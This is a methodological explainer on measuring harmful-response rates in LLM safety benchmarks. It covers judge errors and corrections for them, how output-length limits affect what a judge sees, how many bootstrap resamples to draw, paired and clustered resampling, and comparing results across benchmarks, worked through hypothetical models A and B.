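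Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies. Each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff didn't help much. A judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply from Llama above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

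The paper's conclusion that judges do little better than a coin flip in this setting is true of these replies, which are an unusually hard selection. StrongREJECT had already removed the replies it classified as safe, including most plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right, so the accuracy figures can't be applied to a full set of replies. Some of the errors may also reflect different definitions of harm, because the labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even when the information was wrong.

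The evidence on inflated success rates is stronger, because it concerns the replies that a judge would count as successes. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after. This attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the standard score counts a request as a success if the judge flags any of them, so false alarms accumulate. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged reply to 71% with five. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

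Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does nothing about harmful replies that the judge missed. The result is the share of all replies that are both harmful and flagged:

q × precision = TPR·p

Calculating p also requires dividing by recall. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the judge's precision on A's replies is 79%. The correction gives 15.9%, and dividing that by 0.90 gives the true rate of 17.6%. Schwinn and colleagues couldn't divide by recall because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had judged safe. Their corrected figures are therefore estimates of confirmed successes and may be below the true rates.

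Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge has a precision of 79% on A and 87% on B. On a model whose true rate is 2%, its precision would be 27%, because false alarms would outnumber the real cases. A team that corrects one model's results using precision measured on another can therefore introduce a new error.

### How much recall can matter

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured the precision and recall of four judges on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao used the majority label, which was "harmful" for about 45% of the replies. The last two columns below are calculated from Gao's figures.

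| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report | After correction by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, which misses few harmful replies but flags too many harmless ones. For the other three judges, it moves the rate slightly further from the true value. Qwen2.5-7B misses more than four-fifths of the harmful replies, but it looks like an excellent judge to anyone who checks only the replies it flags, because 94% of those are harmful. Gao also points out that correcting for precision can't fix low recall.

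The three language-model judges were small, and Gao didn't tune their prompt, so part of their low recall may come from the prompt's wording. Zhang's experiment with 12 prompts makes that plausible. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers built the test set to validate it.

The judge's recall was 97% here, but only 38% on the Llama 3 replies that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand. A published recall figure is therefore a poor substitute for labelling the replies being judged.

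### Which replies to label

Labelling all 800 replies from A and B would show which result to believe, and for an evaluation this small it may be affordable. When it isn't, the most useful replies to label are those on which two judges disagree, because at least one verdict must be wrong. But evaluators also need labels for some of the replies on which the judges agree. In Kohli's study, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found several requests on which safety judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

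A reasonable plan is to label every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then weight each label by the number of replies it represents. Suppose two judges have scored B's 400 replies, and the first is the original judge, which marked 112 of them harmful.

| Verdicts on B's replies | Replies | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 90 | 45 | 42 | 84 |
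| Only the first says harmful | 22 | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the second says harmful | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Both say safe | 280 | 70 | 1 | 4 |

The estimated total is 108 harmful replies, or 27%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 43% (63 of the 145 labelled replies), because doubtful cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

In the same table, the first judge caught about 98 of the 108 harmful replies (a TPR of 91%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 292 safe ones (an FPR of 5%). The correction formula isn't needed for these 400 replies, since the weighted labels already estimate the true rate. It becomes useful if the team later runs the same judge on more of B's replies to similar requests.

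The weakest part of the estimate is the last row, where each label stands for four replies. One more harmful reply in that sample would raise B's rate by a percentage point. If the team can label more replies, it should probably choose them from this row. The sample has to be random, because a labeller who picks out suspicious-looking replies will overestimate the rate of harm. The labellers should also not know which model wrote a reply or what the judges decided.

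The team then has to do the same for A. If it labels only B's replies, it will correct the judge's errors for B but not for A.

### When people disagree too

The formulas treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state that they assume either that people don't disagree or that the evaluators have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. In safety work, people do disagree, and some of their disagreements aren't mistakes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, point out that a description of violence may be fine in a tool for journalists but unwelcome in a general chatbot.

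Writing the chosen policy into the judge's prompt does not ensure that the judge will follow it. Alloula and colleagues tried this with 13 judges and found that most kept applying the standard they had learned in training when the stated policy differed from it. A judge can therefore be consistent and still disagree with the human labels, because it is applying a slightly different standard. The labellers also need the written definition, with examples of borderline cases.

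Even careful labellers make different decisions. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of their hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-safe labels, which they considered reliable. Disagreement over the other 5% would still amount to 20 of 400 replies, and the gap between A and B is only 32. Two people should therefore label each selected reply independently, a third should settle any differences, and the team should keep all the original labels.

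The team can then calculate the result separately from each person's labels, just as it did for each judge. Suppose the first annotator found 20 harmful replies among the 30 on which B's judges disagreed, and the second found 12. B's rate would be 27% by the first annotator's labels and 25% by the second's. With a limit of 26%, B would fail by the first set of labels and pass by the second, and the team would need to define harm more clearly before collecting more labels.

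## How does the output-length limit change what is measured?

Judges and human labellers can assess only the text they receive, which depends on both the output-length limit and the judge window. The judge reads everything the model wrote if the limit is 512 tokens and the window is 1,024. If the limit is 1,024 and the window is 512, the model may finish a 1,000-token reply, but the judge misses about the second half.

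Judges can differ in how much of an answer they read. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a way of speeding up language models makes them less safe. One of its judges, Llama Guard 3, read up to 1,024 tokens of each answer, and the other, the HarmBench classifier, read up to 512. This hardly mattered for most of the target models, which could write only 512 tokens. But GPT-OSS-20B could write 1,536, so the judges could disagree about its long answers simply because one had read more. A team comparing two judges should therefore give them the same token limit.

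### What a short limit hides

The most obvious risk is that the limit cuts off a reply before the harmful part. A reply that starts with general background and gives usable instructions only after 600 tokens looks harmless if it is cut off at 512. The same can happen when a model refuses at first and then complies. *HarmBench* tested judges on replies that do this. Its own classifier labelled 96% of them correctly, while matching against a list of refusal phrases was right for 45%. If the limit had left only the opening refusal, no judge could have detected the compliance.

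A short limit can also make a reply look more harmful. Some models begin to answer and then decline, and if the limit cuts off the refusal, the judge sees only the beginning of an answer. The limit can also cut off a late disclaimer, which matters less under some definitions of harm. Under HarmBench's criteria, a reply that does what the request asked is harmful even if it includes warnings, so removing them shouldn't change the verdict, though it could with a judge that gives credit for warnings.

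Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can run out of tokens before they begin the answer. Evaluators must then decide whether to count the output as safe, leave it out or have the judge read the reasoning. Judging the reasoning can be misleading if users never see it, because a harmful label wouldn't show that anyone would have received harmful help.

Whether an unfinished reply is a problem also depends on what evaluators want to measure. If a product stops every reply at 512 tokens, the rate at 512 tokens describes what its users get, at least until they ask the model to continue. The missing text matters when evaluators want to know what the model would do with a higher limit.

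### Why HarmBench chose 512 tokens

HarmBench includes the output-length limit in its definition of the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here N is the number of attacks, y is the behaviour they are meant to elicit, and f_T(x_i) is the target model's T-token reply to attack x_i. The judge c returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Changing T changes the text the judge receives, even if the model and the attacks stay the same.

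HarmBench found that varying the output-length limit, T, changed the attack success rate by up to 30% (presumably percentage points). Because earlier papers did not use a standard limit, it concluded that comparisons between their results were close to meaningless.

They measured this effect as many of those papers did, by counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Extra text can add a refusal phrase to a reply but can't remove one, so the measured success rate can only fall or stay the same as the limit rises. With a judge that assesses the content, the rate can also rise, because a longer reply may reveal harmful instructions. The 30% figure is a good reason to standardise the limit, but it doesn't show how much the limit affects results from a language-model judge.

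HarmBench replaced phrase matching with its classifier and fixed the limit at 512 tokens so that allowing more tokens would barely change the rate. The classifier's criteria probably help, because they require more than a vague or very short attempt but count a clear attempt even if, say, the code contains errors. A judge can often recognise an attempt early in the reply. A judge that requires complete, usable instructions may need much more text, so 512 tokens may be too few for it even on the same replies.

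### Is 512 tokens enough for newer models?

HarmBench tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, which did not reason at length before answering. Potraghloo and colleagues' counts show that 512 tokens can be too few even for ordinary chat models. They tested models that divide the work among subnetworks called experts, and varied how many experts each model used per token. At each setting, they sent each model 472 requests in three versions, one plain and two with attacks, which gave 1,416 replies.

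| Target model | Replies that reached the 512-token limit |
|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.6% with the usual number of experts, 9.7% and 10.2% with fewer |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 13.9% to 22.7%, rising as experts were removed |
| Moonlight | 18.3% to 20.0% |
| Ling-lite | 32.3% to 38.0% |

These shares are the most that a longer limit could change the harmful-response rate. For Qwen1.5-MoE with its usual experts, the maximum is 5.6 points. The real change would probably be smaller, since a reply that already contains 500 tokens of harmful help will usually still be harmful at 1,000. Some replies may also reach the limit because the model has started repeating itself, in which case more tokens would add nothing. For Ling-lite, the maximum is at least 32 points, which is large enough to need checking.

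GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers, so Potraghloo and colleagues gave it three times as many tokens as the other models and set its reasoning effort to low. The model gave no final answer in 3 of its 1,416 responses with the usual number of experts, in 1 with a quarter fewer and in 162 with half as many. In those cases, the judges read the whole output, including the reasoning.

The 162 responses are 11% of the total, while the unmodified model's harmful-response rate averaged about 3% across the three versions of the requests. The way evaluators score missing answers could therefore affect the result more than all the harmful answers combined. Running out of tokens may not explain every missing answer, because removing half the experts can damage the model in other ways.

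Reasoning models can need far more than 512 tokens. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) allowed them up to 32,000, mostly on mathematics. The researchers tried three strategies on each question and kept the one that reached a correct answer with the fewest tokens. Even with this selection, Qwen3-4B's token use ranged from 198 on a set of school-level problems to 4,675 on a competition set. The length needed can therefore vary greatly between benchmarks, but harmful requests may take less thought than competition mathematics, so safety evaluators can't use these figures to choose a limit.

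Cutting off a model's reasoning can also reduce accuracy more than preventing it from reasoning. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, with half its usual token budget, had an accuracy of 17% when the limit truncated its reasoning and 53% when it did no explicit reasoning. Such a failure lowers the score on an accuracy benchmark, but it could make the model look safer on a safety benchmark, because a model that never reaches an answer gives no harmful help.

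Neither study measured harmful responses, so it is uncertain how much a 512-token limit would distort a reasoning model's safety results. But the limit is a poor default for these models because it can end the output before the answer starts.

### When the limit affects one model more than another

Giving two models the same limit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Let u be the share of a model's replies that are unfinished, and let h be the share of those that look safe but would be harmful if the model had finished them. Ignoring errors in the other direction,

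measured rate = full-length rate − u·h

Suppose h is 0.5 for two models, but one leaves 5% of its replies unfinished and the other 15%. The first model's rate is then 2.5 points too low and the second's 7.5. The gap between them is wrong by 5 points, and the wordier model looks safer than it is.

Leaving out unfinished replies can introduce another bias. Refusals are often short and compliant replies tend to be longer, so this rule would mostly remove compliant replies. It would also mean comparing the models on different requests, since they won't all reach the length limit on the same ones.

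Evaluators can't infer the number of unfinished replies from the harmful-response rate. In Potraghloo and colleagues' results for the unmodified models, Moonlight's harmful-response rate averages 72% across the three versions of the requests and Ling-lite's averages 36%, but Ling-lite reached the limit almost twice as often. The number can also differ between two versions of one model, as it did when the researchers removed experts from Qwen1.5-MoE. A comparison therefore needs a separate count for each model and setting.

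### Cutting saved replies

The simplest way to check the effect of the limit is to generate every reply once, at the longest limit the team can run, and then cut the saved replies to shorter lengths. This works because an ordinary language model chooses each token from the text so far. If that text doesn't mention the limit, the first 512 tokens of a 2,048-token reply are what the model would have written with a limit of 512.

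The evaluators save each reply's tokens and whether the model finished. They cut the replies at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, counted with the target model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), and send every version to the same judge configuration. The judge window has to fit the full reply, because if the judge reads only 512 tokens, its verdicts can't show the effect of a higher limit.

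A reply that finished within 256 tokens is the same at every length limit, so it needs only one verdict. Judging it again would cost money and could add random changes in the verdict unrelated to length.

For models A and B, the results might look like this:

| Limit (tokens) | A | A's unfinished replies | B | B's unfinished replies | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 15.5% | 130 | 24% | 118 | 8.5 |
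| 512 | 20% | 40 | 28% | 32 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 20.5% | 14 | 28.5% | 11 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 21% | 4 | 28.5% | 4 | 7.5 |

In this example, a limit of 256 tokens would be too low to support a claim about either model's rate, although the gap between the two rates hardly changes. From 512 tokens up, each rate moves by no more than a point, so the team could reasonably keep 512 as its limit for similar requests to these two models. It would need to check again for a reasoning model.

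Generating new replies at each limit would be less precise, because replies, like verdicts, can change between runs even at temperature zero. Potraghloo and colleagues ran one unmodified model twice at temperature zero, and 112 of the 1,416 pairs of replies differed within the first 40 characters. When they reran seven unmodified models with the requests in a different order, the harmful-response rate changed by up to 2.75 points. A change that large would be enough to hide the differences between the three longer limits in the table above.

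Comparing published results at different limits is even riskier. Potraghloo and colleagues used a different set of requests in their 256-token runs than in their 512-token runs, so differences between the two don't isolate the effect of the limit. The researchers warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. With the same attack and judge, the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE has a rate of 35.7% at 256 tokens and 46.6% at 512, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a rate of 51.3% at 256 and 43.6% at 512.

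### When cutting is not enough

Cutting saved replies short doesn't show how a model would respond if it were told the limit. If a system prompt asks for fewer than 300 words, the model may skip the background and start with the instructions, which the first 300 words of a longer reply wouldn't show. The team therefore has to generate new replies at each limit. It also has to do this when a reasoning model receives a token budget and adjusts its reasoning to it, or when software interrupts the reasoning and makes the model answer.

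A sensitivity analysis of output length should change only the limit. The three strategies that Liu and colleagues compared also differ in their prompts and temperatures. That makes sense for saving tokens, but a difference in results between two of these strategies wouldn't show the effect of the limit.

Testing diffusion language models at a different output length also requires generating new replies. These models fill in a block of text of preset length instead of writing one token after another, so changing the length can change the whole reply. *TrustLDM* (2026) reports that the models' harmful-response rate rose from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. When the researchers placed extra text after the space for the reply, the rate peaked at around 512 tokens and fell sharply at 1,024, largely because the output became repetitive or meaningless. For these models, a lower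 rate at a longer length can mean that the model is working badly.

In some tests, later messages depend on the model's earlier replies. In a conversation with several turns, a shorter first reply may change the user's next message. An automated attack that stops after its first apparent success may make more attempts if a short limit hides that success. Shortening the final replies afterwards doesn't reproduce these effects, so the team has to repeat the whole test with the new limit.

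### Bounds for unfinished replies

Sometimes a team has only the replies that it saved at 512 tokens, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model. It can still calculate how much the missing text could matter. If H finished replies are harmful, U replies are unfinished and the total is n, then the full-length harmful-response rate lies between

H/n and (H + U)/n

The lower bound assumes that none of the unfinished replies would have been harmful, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would.

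| Model | Finished replies | Harmful among them | Unfinished replies | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 72 | 40 | 18% | 28% |
| B | 368 | 100 | 32 | 25% | 33% |

The gap is smallest if all of A's unfinished replies and none of B's are harmful, which gives 25 − 28 = −3 points. It is largest in the opposite case, at 33 − 18 = 15 points. Within these bounds, A could be the less safe model, or B's rate of harmful replies could be above a limit of 30%.

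The bounds on the gap are 18 points wide because 10% of A's replies and 8% of B's are unfinished. Testing more requests wouldn't narrow the bounds unless the models also finished a larger share of their replies. The bounds also depend on the judge's verdicts on the finished replies being correct, and they apply only to these 400 requests. With sampling error included, A's range of 18–28% widens to roughly 14–32%.

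Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful because they combine two unlikely extremes. A gap of −3 points requires all 40 of A's unfinished replies to be harmful and all 32 of B's to be harmless, even though both models received the same requests. The calculation also leaves out everything the models wrote before they reached the limit.

That text can narrow the bounds. The original results of 80 and 112 harmful replies include 8 unfinished replies from A and 12 from B. If those verdicts are right, and later text can't undo harmful help under the definition of harm used, these replies will stay harmful however they end. A's rate is then at least 20% and B's at least 28%, while the upper bounds stay the same. The gap now lies between 0 and 13 points, so A and B could tie, but A could not have the higher rate on these requests.

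The team can also ask how different the two models' unfinished replies would have to be to reverse the result. This is known as a tipping-point analysis. If h_A and h_B are the shares of unfinished replies that would be harmful,

gap = (28 + 32·h_B − 40·h_A) / 400

If the same share of A's and B's unfinished replies are harmful, B's overall harmful rate is 5 to 7 points higher than A's. If none of B's unfinished replies are harmful, A would have the higher rate only if more than 70% of its own were. If a quarter of B's are harmful, that threshold rises to 90%. Only 20% of A's finished replies were harmful, but this may be too low an estimate for its unfinished ones, since longer replies are more likely to be compliant.

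If the team can still run the models, it can avoid most of these assumptions by letting them finish the incomplete replies. With an open model, it can supply the request and the saved tokens and have the model continue. Potraghloo and colleagues used the same technique to switch between versions of a model partway through a reply. For A and B, the team would extend only 72 replies instead of generating 800 new ones. If four replies per model were still unfinished at 2,048 tokens, as in the earlier example, the worst-case range for the gap would narrow from 18 points to 2.

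## How many bootstrap resamples are enough?

For most benchmark results, 10,000 bootstrap resamples are enough, and the choice of what to resample matters much more than the count. The count only affects how precisely a computer approximates an interval that the data already determine. Unlike the judge or the output-length limit, it can't change what a benchmark measures.

### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

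The evaluators can't send A and B thousands of fresh sets of requests, so they use the replies they already have to represent all the replies they could have collected.

1. Draw 400 labels at random from A's 400, putting each one back before the next draw. Some replies come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Do the same with B's labels.
3. Calculate the gap. One resample might give 19.25% for A and 29% for B, a gap of 9.75 points.
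4. Repeat these steps many times. The number of repeats is the bootstrap count, which statisticians write as B (no relation to model B).
5. Sort the gaps and take the middle 95% of them as the interval. With B = 999, it runs from the 25th value to the 975th.

The resampled gaps between the two models are nearly normally distributed around 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0, which is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error. The interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, the same as the one from the standard formula.

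### Statistical error and simulation error

The interval is 12 points wide because of sampling error, which can be reduced by using more requests but not more resamples. With 400 requests, the interval would still run from 2 to 14 even after a million resamples.

Simulation error comes from drawing a finite number of resamples. If two people bootstrap the same labels with different random numbers, their endpoints will differ slightly. The standard deviation of an endpoint across such runs is approximately

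√(α(1 − α)/B) / f(q)

Here α is the share of resamples that should fall below the endpoint (0.025 for the lower end of a 95% interval), q is the endpoint, and f(q) is the height of the bootstrap distribution at q. The numerator is the random error in the share of resamples below q, and dividing by f(q) converts that error into percentage points. If the bootstrap distribution is normal, the result for a 95% interval is about 2.7 standard errors divided by √B.

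| Bootstrap count | Simulation error of each endpoint (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

The lower endpoint of the interval for the difference between A and B is about 2 points above zero, so no reasonable bootstrap count would change the conclusion that B is worse. With 1,000 resamples, the simulation error is about as large as the effect of relabelling one reply, which is 0.25 points.

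### A borderline case

The number of resamples can matter when an endpoint of the interval is very close to zero. Suppose model A still gives 80 harmful replies but model B gives fewer than 112. The last three columns of the table below show the chance that a bootstrap run produces an interval that includes zero.

| Model B's harmful replies | Gap (points) | Expected share of resamples with no gap or a reversed one | B = 999 | B = 9,999 | B = 99,999 |
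|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 8 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 105 | 6.25 | 2.0% | 14% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 104 | 6 | 2.4% | 44% | 24% | 1% |

With 104 harmful replies and 999 resamples, the choice of random seed would nearly determine whether the gap counts as statistically significant. *Standard and reference-based conditional mean imputation* (Wolbers, Noci and colleagues, 2022) reports similar odds for clinical trials. When the true one-sided p-value is 2%, 999 resamples give an estimate above 2.5% about 15% of the time, and 9,999 resamples do so 0.03% of the time.

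Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the interval's endpoint still contains simulation error. Drawing more resamples reduces that error but doesn't make the evidence stronger. If model B had given 103 harmful replies instead of 104, the interval would include zero no matter how many resamples the team drew.

### Where the rules of thumb come from

The older advice is to use about 200 resamples for a standard error and about 1,000 for a confidence interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) traces both figures to a 1993 textbook by Efron and Tibshirani. Another textbook, by Davison and Hinkley, recommends at least 999 for confidence intervals and tests.

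Hesterberg considers these numbers too low. They were chosen when computers were slower, by comparing simulation error with the much larger statistical error. He would rather take the data as given and ask whether two people analysing it would get the same answer. He suggests 1,000 resamples for a rough approximation, 10,000 for routine use and more when the result is borderline.

He also gives a figure of about 15,000 resamples for high accuracy. With that many, there is a 95% chance that the true share of the bootstrap distribution below the interval's lower endpoint is between 2.25% and 2.75%, when the target is 2.5%. About 5,000 are enough if the team uses the resamples only to estimate a standard error and then builds the interval from the normal or t distribution. That method is less noisy because it uses all the resamples instead of the few in each tail, but it assumes the distribution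 is roughly normal.

Some simulation studies have found 1,000 resamples sufficient. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) compared counts of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found noticeably worse performance only at 10. In *Meta-analysis of median survival times with inverse-variance weighting* (2025), raising the count from 1,000 to 10,000 had little effect on estimated standard errors.

These findings are compatible with Hesterberg's advice. Studies of this kind often judge a method by its *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value over many datasets. Using few resamples makes some intervals too short and others too long, and these errors roughly cancel out in the coverage. Hesterberg compares this to flipping a coin to decide between a 94% and a 96% interval. The coverage is right on average, but a team that publishes one interval may publish one that is too short or too long.

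Another approach is to decide how far the interval's endpoints may move because of random resampling. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) chose the count for one stage of its analysis so that, about 90% of the time, neither endpoint would move by more than 3% of the interval's width. For a single endpoint of a normal 95% interval, that standard requires about 1,400 resamples.

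More extreme tails need more resamples. The simulation error is about 12.6 standard errors divided by √B for a 99.9% interval, compared with 2.7 for a 95% interval. The number of resamples also limits how small a p-value can be. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used 5,000 resamples, so its two-sided p-values move in steps of 0.0004. When almost no resamples fell in the tail, the study reported p < 0.001 and never p = 0. A team that tests many pairs of models and corrects for the number of tests may therefore need many more resamples.

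Computing time rarely limits the number of resamples, because redrawing stored labels needs no new replies or verdicts. It can when each resample involves fitting a statistical model. Wolbers and colleagues needed 5.2 hours on a laptop for 10,000 resamples, or almost two seconds each.

### Redraw whatever is independent

Drawing single replies at random is appropriate only if the requests are independent. Suppose the 400 requests are really 100 scenarios, each in four paraphrases. A model that helps with one version will often help with the others, so four paraphrases carry less information than four unrelated requests. If each scenario has m versions and the correlation between their labels is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

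√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With four paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √2.5, or 1.58. The 400 requests then give only as much information as 160 independent ones, and the standard error of the gap rises from 3.0 to 4.8 points. The interval now runs from about −1 to 17, which includes zero, so it no longer shows that B is worse.

The remedy is to resample whole scenarios, keeping each one's four paraphrases together. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well language models defend against social engineering, did this with 20 families of scenarios and 10,000 resamples. The same applies when a model answers each request several times. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests under many conditions, and resampled whole requests with all their results.

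The effect can be larger than in the paraphrase example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjusted standard error was three times as large as the unadjusted one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

If a benchmark fixes each harm category's share of requests, the team should redraw requests within each category to keep the mix constant. HarmBench, for example, always has 100 copyright requests among its 400, so a new set built to the same design would also have 100. Redrawing whole categories would instead show how the result might change with another selection of categories.

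### Keep pairs together

Models A and B answered the same requests, and some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful reply from any model. Resampling each model's replies separately doesn't account for this. In a paired bootstrap, the team instead resamples the requests and uses both models' labels for each one.

Suppose 60 requests drew harmful replies from both models, 20 drew them only from A, and 52 drew them only from B. The rates are still 20% and 28%, but the paired standard error of the difference is 2.1 points instead of 3.0. Without pairing, the team would need about twice as many requests to get the same precision.

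| What the team redraws | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's replies separately | 3.0 | 2.1 to 13.9 |
| Requests, with both models' replies | 2.1 | 3.9 to 12.1 |
| Scenarios of four paraphrases, separately for each model | 4.8 | −1.3 to 17.3 |
| Scenarios, with both models' replies | 3.3 | 1.5 to 14.5 |

The last row assumes that the correlation of 0.5 also holds for the difference between the models' labels. This is the row to report if the requests are paraphrases. The lower endpoint differs by as much as 5 points between rows, about 20 times its simulation error at B = 1,000.

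Miller calls the gain from pairing "free", because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Pairing could widen the interval if one model tended to fail where the other succeeded, but that would be a real pattern in the data, and the interval should reflect it.

### When there are too few scenarios to redraw

Redrawing scenarios works poorly when there are only a few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on two capability benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic has many variants of each mathematics template, and SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew small test sets and counted how often the 95% interval contained the score on the full pool.

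With 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates, an ordinary interval contained that score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, or 93% with 20 templates. On SWE-bench, intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and 0% when they came from one. With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has zero width however many resamples are drawn.

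Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widen the ordinary interval by the factor given above. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was lower when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, at 76% for problems from 10 templates. The correction may also work less well for attack success rates, which often use a similar any-attempt rule, and Qiu did not test it on safety data.

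### When a formula is better than the bootstrap

For a simple harmful-response rate, the team may not need any resamples. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or statistic is complicated, because standard formulas give the same answer with many questions. He recommends reporting standard errors, adjusting them for related questions, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how small a difference the test could detect. With 400 requests and a paired standard error of 2.1 points, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5.8 points.

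He also suggests averaging several answers to each question. In one of his examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as Kendall's tau or a rate corrected for the judge's errors. For a corrected rate, the team also has to redraw the human-labelled replies that it used to measure those errors.

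Neither the usual formula nor the bootstrap is reliable when the sample or the number of harmful replies is very small. If a model gives no harmful replies to 25 requests, every resample also contains none, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula gives the same result. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, includes the true rates that could plausibly have produced no harmful replies, and its 95% interval runs from 0% to 13.7%. With one harmful reply in 25, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 12%, while the exact one is 0.1% to 20.4%.

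Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Intervals from both the bootstrap and the usual formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), missed the true rate too often. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples, so a low resample count doesn't explain why its intervals missed too often.

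For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula available in standard software) or a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. For comparing two models and for related questions, they prefer Bayesian methods, which did best in their simulations. Those methods had some advantage because they used the same assumptions that generated the data, but they generally still performed well when the researchers changed the data.

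Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues mainly about small samples. With 400 requests, the choice of formula makes little difference. A's interval is 16.1% to 23.9% by the usual formula and 16.4% to 24.2% by Wilson's. The choice matters more for a category with 25 requests, or for a very safe model with only a few harmful replies.

### When the count needs a check

The bootstrap count needs checking only if an endpoint of the confidence interval is close to a value that decides the conclusion, such as zero, a safety threshold or a margin the team declared in advance. A workable rule is to draw B = 10,000 resamples, calculate the simulation error as 2.7 times the standard error divided by √B, and check whether the endpoint is within three simulation errors of the deciding value. If the distribution is clearly skewed, Hesterberg suggests estimating the simulation error by resampling the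 10,000 bootstrap results.

For A and B, three times the simulation error is 0.24 points, well below the 2.1 points between the lower endpoint and zero, so the team can leave the bootstrap count out of its sensitivity analysis. With 104 harmful replies from model B, the normal approximation puts the endpoint only about 0.2 points above zero, so the team should increase the count to a million to cut the simulation error to a tenth. It should still describe the result as borderline, because 0.24 points is about one reply in 400, so a single changed verdict could reverse the conclusion.

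## Would another benchmark give the same answer?

More resamples or a better judge can only refine the result for the 400 requests that A and B answered. A second benchmark uses different requests and may also measure a different property of the models. If B looks worse than A on one benchmark and better on another, both results can therefore be correct.

### The same property or a different one

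HarmBench and StrongREJECT both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so evaluators can use one to check a result from the other. If the two rank models A and B differently, a general claim that B gives harmful help more often is in doubt. One benchmark may be flawed, or the ranking may really depend on the kinds of request each benchmark covers.

Many other safety benchmarks measure something else:

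| Benchmark | Task | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups | The answer the passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none |
| TruthfulQA | Factual multiple-choice questions | The true answer |
| Anthropic's sycophancy questions | Opinion questions from users who reveal their own views | The answer that resists the user's view |
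| XSTest and OR-Bench | 125 unsafe requests and 375 safe ones, many of which look unsafe | Refusing the unsafe requests and answering the safe ones |

Suppose B gives more harmful help than A but flatters users less. These results describe different properties of the models, so neither casts doubt on the other. In ICH's terms, running a benchmark for another property is a supplementary analysis, not a sensitivity analysis. A team needs one to claim that B is less safe overall, but not to claim only that B answers more harmful requests.

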